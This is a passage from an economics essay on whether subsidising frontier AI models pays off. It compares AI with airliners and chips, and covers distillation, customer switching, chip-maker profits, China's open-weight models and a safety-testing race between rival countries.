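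The disagreement matters because a leader can make distillation harder by policing who uses its models, but can do little about talented researchers abroad. Sayem Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that a crackdown on distillation, together with chip controls, could put Chinese models up to nine months behind, though even that would add only a few months to the lead.

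Open weights save other firms from having to train a model from scratch. Graylin recounts that the American coding company Cursor advertised Composer 2 as its own model, but had adapted it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, and developers have made over 180,000 variants of them. A firm that downloads open weights gets its rival's finished product, whereas memory chip makers learned only partly from their rivals' output. This makes it harder for a government to keep the benefits of its subsidy at home, at least if the firms it supports publish their models.

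Followers may stop publishing their weights, though. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the best followers stopped publishing weights, the leaders would have more room to raise prices.

User feedback is also hard to copy, and it helped Google stay ahead of Microsoft in search. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that something similar could happen in AI, perhaps in coding, and call recursive self-improvement the extreme case. They doubt that the effect will be general, because the most useful data sits on customers' servers and corporate contracts usually bar developers from training on it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) is less dismissive and suggests that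 closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

### Whether customers leave

Market shares change quickly. Demirer and colleagues studied Microsoft's cloud service Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage. The same ten had about 30 percent in September, and none had been released by February. Anthropic's share peaked at about 50 percent early in the year, Google then took the lead with just over 40 percent, and xAI took share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August. Fradkin's earlier *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that use of a new model settles within weeks of its release.

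Prices for a given level of quality have fallen sharply. After two years, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much. Yet the average price customers paid per token (a word or piece of a word) hardly changed in 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and often charge about the same for its successor. A developer can therefore hold its price while it keeps up with the frontier, but if it falls behind, it will soon have little that customers want to buy.

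The evidence that individual customers switch is much weaker. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the new model drew almost all its usage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on OpenAI's or Google's models. Some successful releases from Google and xAI did not visibly displace other models at first. In a market growing this fast, shares can change a great deal even if existing customers don't switch, because new work goes to new models.

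*When the Model Retires* (2026) tests switching more directly, because a developer that withdraws a model forces its customers to choose again. Open-source projects named a replacement in 2,236 cases. They moved to another provider in only 8 percent of those cases, and in another 16 percent they added a second provider and kept the first. Projects whose software had broken when the model disappeared were no more likely to switch providers.

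Many customers use several models, but this is a poor guide to how easily they would leave one. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, 82 percent had used at least two chat assistants in the past six months. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 81 percent of large companies use three or more model families, but only 11 percent of teams changed provider in a year.

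Customers could still keep prices down without switching if their threat to switch were credible. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models restrain prices mainly through this threat. But the restraint appears to be weak. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote their essay, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet the open-weight share of OpenRouter usage fell from 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent in December. Either customers value something the benchmarks don't measure, or they are reluctant to switch. In both cases, closed developers have some power over price.

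OpenRouter's users are mostly start-ups and app developers, and the marketplace is designed to make switching easy, so these results probably understate how likely customers elsewhere are to stay with one provider. Still, a large enough saving can outweigh the inconvenience of switching. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

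Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make switching harder. They accumulate memories of past work, rely on company data stored with the provider and use tools in formats that differ between providers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* concludes that switching could therefore become more costly even as token prices fall. Large customers are trying to keep switching easy. JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could move between outside models and not be "beholden to any one model provider".

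### What a short lead is worth

The Boeing-Airbus game gives a sole producer a profit of 100 but does not specify how long it takes to earn. Suppose that developing the product costs 50 and that a firm with no rivals earns 15 a year after running costs. Ten years alone then yields 150 − 50 = 100, the same prize as in the game. Suppose also that the margin disappears as soon as a rival catches up. Ignoring interest, the result depends on how long the firm is alone:

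| Months alone | Earned after running costs | Profit after development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | −45 |
| 8 | 10 | −40 |
| 12 | 15 | −35 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 120 | 150 | 100 |

With a one-year lead, the firm loses 35. It would need a 40-month lead to break even. A government could pay the firm 35 to go ahead, but if all the customers are abroad, the country as a whole would be 35 worse off.

The result changes if some customers stay. Suppose the firm has one year alone and then earns 5 a year for the next nine. Its profit is 15 + 45 − 50 = 10. It would break even if it earned about 3.9 a year after the first year, roughly a quarter of its original margin. Whether the lead lasts four months or eight makes a difference of only 5. The sceptics' case therefore depends less on the length of the lag than on how easily customers leave, which is also where their evidence is weakest.

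Investors appear to expect margins to last. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated the cash flows that would justify the valuations at which OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($965 billion) raised money in spring 2026. In his main scenario, about three quarters of the value comes from cash flows more than ten years away. But the companies might also earn money in other ways, such as royalties on drugs their models help discover, and investors may be wrong.

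But the worked case leaves out the cost of staying ahead, since the firm pays the 50 only once. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that frontier training runs have become about 2.4 times as expensive each year since 2016, a pace that would multiply the cost by nearly 14 in three years. They compare AI developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent its scanner revenue trying to stay ahead.

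Rising costs could eventually help the firms that survive. A model costs the same to train however many people use it, so a developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. On OpenRouter, the number of companies making closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that even Meta and xAI, with almost unlimited money, are struggling to keep up. If competition pushed prices too low to cover training, weaker developers would drop out and the rest could raise prices again, which might make a lead that earned little at first worth a lot.

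Open weights make it harder for one company to take the whole market, because any company with enough chips can sell a published model for little more than the cost of running it. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models that were each available from ten or more providers. But someone has to keep paying to train models that others can sell, and Chinese developers, some of them with state support, may not do so forever. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore want a coalition of middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. This would also be a subsidy, but one meant to keep AI cheap for customers at home, which is how Europe got most of its benefit from the Airbus A300.

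## What a subsidy would buy: models compared with chips and aircraft

A subsidy that keeps AI cheap at home can be worthwhile even if nobody earns a rent, but one meant to pay for itself at foreigners' expense has to meet the five conditions listed earlier. The table applies those conditions to airliners, advanced AI chips, and frontier models.

Most of the airliner entries come from the Airbus studies. On learning, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026) argues that the West helped China's aircraft industry. Much of the chip column draws on Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which compares China with the United States and its allies at each stage of the AI supply chain.

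| Condition | Airliners | Advanced chips | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents last | A good design sells for about 20 years | Yes so far; Chinese rivals are well behind | Doubtful; leads last months, though many customers stay |
| Sellers stay few | Yes | Yes; three firms make the memory that AI chips need | Partly; about ten closed developers, plus open-weight rivals |
| Learning stays at home | Mostly, though China has gained | Not in early memory chips; export controls now slow its spread | Little of what is in a released model; more of what depends on compute |
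| Subsidy changes what firms do | Yes, in the case of Airbus | Yes, in China | Cash does little; power and export controls do more |
| Rivals don't match it | They did, until a 1992 agreement set limits | They do | They have started to |

Chips fit the theory better than models do, partly because rivals cannot download a chip factory as they can some models. TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have at 7 nanometres.

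### Who earns the profits

For now, most of the profit goes to the chip companies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines the securities filing that Anthropic amended in November before selling shares to the public. The table compares Anthropic's third-quarter results with those NVIDIA published for the quarter to 25 October and with the TSMC figures in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

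| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit ($ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |
| TSMC | 46.7 | 27.4 | 59% |

Operating profit overstates rent because it includes the return shareholders need on their capital. But Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks in that quarter, more than Anthropic's entire revenue. It did so while doubling its sales in a year, so it is almost certainly earning rents.

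Anthropic's third-quarter loss makes its business look weaker than it is. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. That margin is respectable for a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, but far below Nvidia's.

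The filing also contains evidence on whether customers leave, which is the weakest part of the sceptics' case. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent before, was about 900 percent. These customers are clearly not leaving, but the figure doesn't prove that they are captive, because they may have increased their spending on rival models just as fast. In the sceptics' favour, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, possibly because competitors were cutting their own prices.

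Investors are betting on much larger profits. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Where the profits are made affects who ends up with a subsidy. Suppose suppliers can deliver only 100 chips this year and developers have $100 to spend on them, so each chip costs $1. If a government gives the developers another $10, they bid the price up to $1.10 for the same 100 chips, and the suppliers keep the extra $10. Real supply is not completely fixed, and long contracts protect some buyers, but the premium Anthropic pays for compute at short notice suggests supply is tight. Part of an American subsidy would then go to Nvidia, which has little need for it. Another part would go abroad, to TSMC in Taiwan and to the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, which together make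 about 85 percent of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

### Whether learning stays at home

Avi Goldfarb and Daniel Trefler made an early application of strategic trade theory to AI in *AI and International Trade* (2018). They thought economies of scale in data and expertise might produce rents, but argued that the case for national support also depends on how much knowledge stays where firms create it. That was hard to judge in 2018 because AI researchers published freely, yet much of their skill was concentrated in a few places.

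Developments since then suggest that the knowledge is hard to keep at home. Every model that has advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have followed three to fourteen months later. American firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Rhodium Group thinks Chinese developers kept up despite this gap through better algorithms, distillation, evasion of export controls and loopholes in them.

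Some learning does seem to stay with whoever has the hardware. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trailed the United States mainly because it had less compute. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. A laboratory with less compute runs fewer experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best may leave for a better-equipped one.

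Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That would be the kind of learning by doing that the theory requires, at least until rivals' models could do the same. But Anthropic has reached this point without a large federal subsidy.

### What public money would change

By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The mission selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). These projects apply AI to scientific problems, so the money does not subsidize building frontier models, but it gives a sense of scale. In November, Anthropic raised $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026). The whole $5 billion would have covered less than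 four weeks of Anthropic's operating expenses.

A cash subsidy would therefore change little while investors are this willing to fund developers, but it could matter a great deal if they became less willing. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 times its current annual revenue, over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. A government promise of support if revenue fell short might keep construction going through a slump, but it would also encourage developers to take bigger risks at taxpayers' expense.

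Unlike a grant, a contract gives the government something in return. If the Pentagon pays for a model that runs on a classified network, the developer does work it might otherwise have skipped, whereas buying a standard subscription only adds one more customer to a market that already has many.

Power and permits probably offer more. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double what the United States will have. Huawei's main AI system needs about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, which reduces the Chinese figure to the equivalent of 110 gigawatts. American developers face queues for grid connections, backlogs for equipment and slow permits. A faster permit costs taxpayers little and lets private investors build what they already want to. But it helps every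 developer in the country, so it doesn't by itself create rents for any of them.

Export controls, like Europe's subsidy in the entry game, work by affecting the foreign firm. They are meant to make it harder for Chinese developers to compete, and Liang's complaint suggests that they do. But American chip companies lose sales, and the controls also give China a reason to build its own industry. The Chinese memory maker YMTC was badly hurt when Washington restricted its access to American technology in 2022, but it had 13 percent of the world market for flash storage by early 2026. CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, has increased its share of the world's capacity for conventional memory from 10 percent to over 16 percent since 2024, though it is still two or three years behind the leaders.

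### A state-backed product that costs nothing

China's open-weight models are an odd case for strategic trade theory, because their developers give away the product that is supposed to earn the rent. The House Select Committee on the CCP and the House Homeland Security Committee, which attributed much of China's progress to distillation, believe that giving the models away is deliberate. The Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of an inquiry the two committees began in April.

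The committees claim that American companies of all sizes are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help sustain them. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees take the stricter terms in some new licences as evidence that China has begun to seek a return on this strategy.

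The committees' evidence on adoption comes largely from three companies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, used the models for customer support, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb's assistant, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, runs on American providers' servers and handles about 80,000 interactions a day. But the committees found that Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). At least in these two cases, American companies have so far benefited from research that was paid for in China.

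Competition within China is another, less strategic explanation for the losses. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut permanent. More than thirty provincial governments back rival firms, and Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions, not national security, as the reason for its investments.

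State subsidies can easily coexist with a price war, since they keep firms competing that would otherwise have quit. But the combination is bad for rents because it violates the second condition.

The free models China has already released would limit how much its developers could charge later to recover the losses. Suppose that a free model saves a company 100 a year and that a newer one, under a stricter licence, would save it 130. The developer can charge at most 30, because the company can keep using the free model, which nobody can recall. If a rival then gives away a model that saves 125, the developer can charge at most 5. The old free model limits prices less as new models improve, and once they save the company 300, it leaves room for a price of 200. But prices could rise that far only if all the Chinese developers stopped giving away good models and American and European developers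 offered nothing comparable.

Beijing might be able to enforce such restraint at home. It could also try to earn the money elsewhere. Rhodium Group expects it to use the models' popularity to sell Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres with Chinese chips. There is a precedent in telecoms, where Beijing reportedly told Chinese carriers to reserve at least 70 percent of their 4G equipment orders and more than 90 percent of their 5G orders for Huawei and ZTE. From that protected home market, the two companies went on to win about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7.

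The committees draw the same parallel, noting that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. They add that replacing a model can take months and that tracing the models derived from it is harder than finding a radio mast. But a customer who downloads a model doesn't depend on its developer for repairs or spare parts the way a telecoms company depends on its equipment supplier. The shortage of Chinese AI chips will also leave China with few data centres to sell abroad before 2030.

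China can hurt American developers without earning anything. Companies that send routine work to cheap Chinese models can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90 percent, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending partly by doing this. These savings benefit American customers at the expense of American developers. If the committees' alarm is justified, the main reason is security.

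### Paying for security instead of profit

The Manhattan Project's backers wanted a weapon and had no interest in export profits. If a lead in AI makes a country safer, it may be worth paying for even if developers never earn a rent.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy is leading AI policy in the wrong direction. She accepts that it captures one danger, the enormous responsibility held by single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse a model a company has released. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time to deal with these threats, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

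The analogy also has an economic flaw. The government had to fund the atomic bomb because no private investor would have, whereas investors are eager to fund frontier AI.

Supporters of a national programme can answer that even a short lead is valuable in security. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws on a large scale. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said this put China under "one-way transparency", because the United States could see Chinese vulnerabilities that China could not yet find. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that by September an American developer had judged a new open-weight model from Zhipu comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, five months after the American model was thought too dangerous to release. A five-month lead alone would not have repaid the development cost in the earlier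 worked case, but a government can fix many flaws in that time, and the repairs still work after the rival catches up.

This is a good argument for spending on defence, such as finding and repairing security flaws in hospitals, banks and power grids, or protecting model weights from theft, because few private customers will pay to secure a whole country. The argument is weaker for paying developers to build more capable models, since Anthropic built Mythos without a government programme like the Manhattan Project.

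### When rivals respond

Governments are already reacting to one another. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees also want to "build the American alternative". If both countries support models that anyone can use for free, users everywhere will benefit most, much as airlines around the world gained from the A300.

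A country that is behind in AI can also retaliate in a different market where it is ahead, which the Brander-Spencer model leaves out. In 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium as an early response to American chip controls. Germanium goes into the fibre-optic cables that data centres need. In October 2025, China announced that it would require licences even for magnets made abroad if they contained as little as 0.1 percent of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

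A race for security adds the risk that governments or developers save time by cutting safety work. Suppose two countries are level and either can take the lead by skipping safety tests. The country that leads gains 30 and the other loses 30. Each country that skips the tests also adds a 5 percent chance of an accident in which both countries would lose 200 each, an expected loss of 10 for each country.

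| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 0, B 0 | A −40, B 20 |
| A skips | A 20, B −40 | A −20, B −20 |

A and B are each better off skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip and lose 20, although both could have had 0. When governments subsidise rival exporters, customers in other countries at least get cheaper goods, but here those countries would share the danger of an accident.

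The result depends on how much a lead is worth. If it were worth less than 10, each country would do better to test, whatever the other did. So a government that believes a lead would be decisive has more reason to cut corners, even if the belief is mistaken, and if it persuades its rival of the same thing, the rival has more reason to cut corners too.

Rhodium Group sees signs of both pressures. Beijing wants to regulate frontier models without slowing its own developers in a cyber arms race. Fear of uncontrolled cyberattacks is also pushing both governments towards similar rules on who may use the most powerful models, and might lead to serious talks on safety. In the example, an agreement to keep testing is worth 20 to each country, but either could gain another 20 by secretly breaking it, so each would need a way to check on the other.
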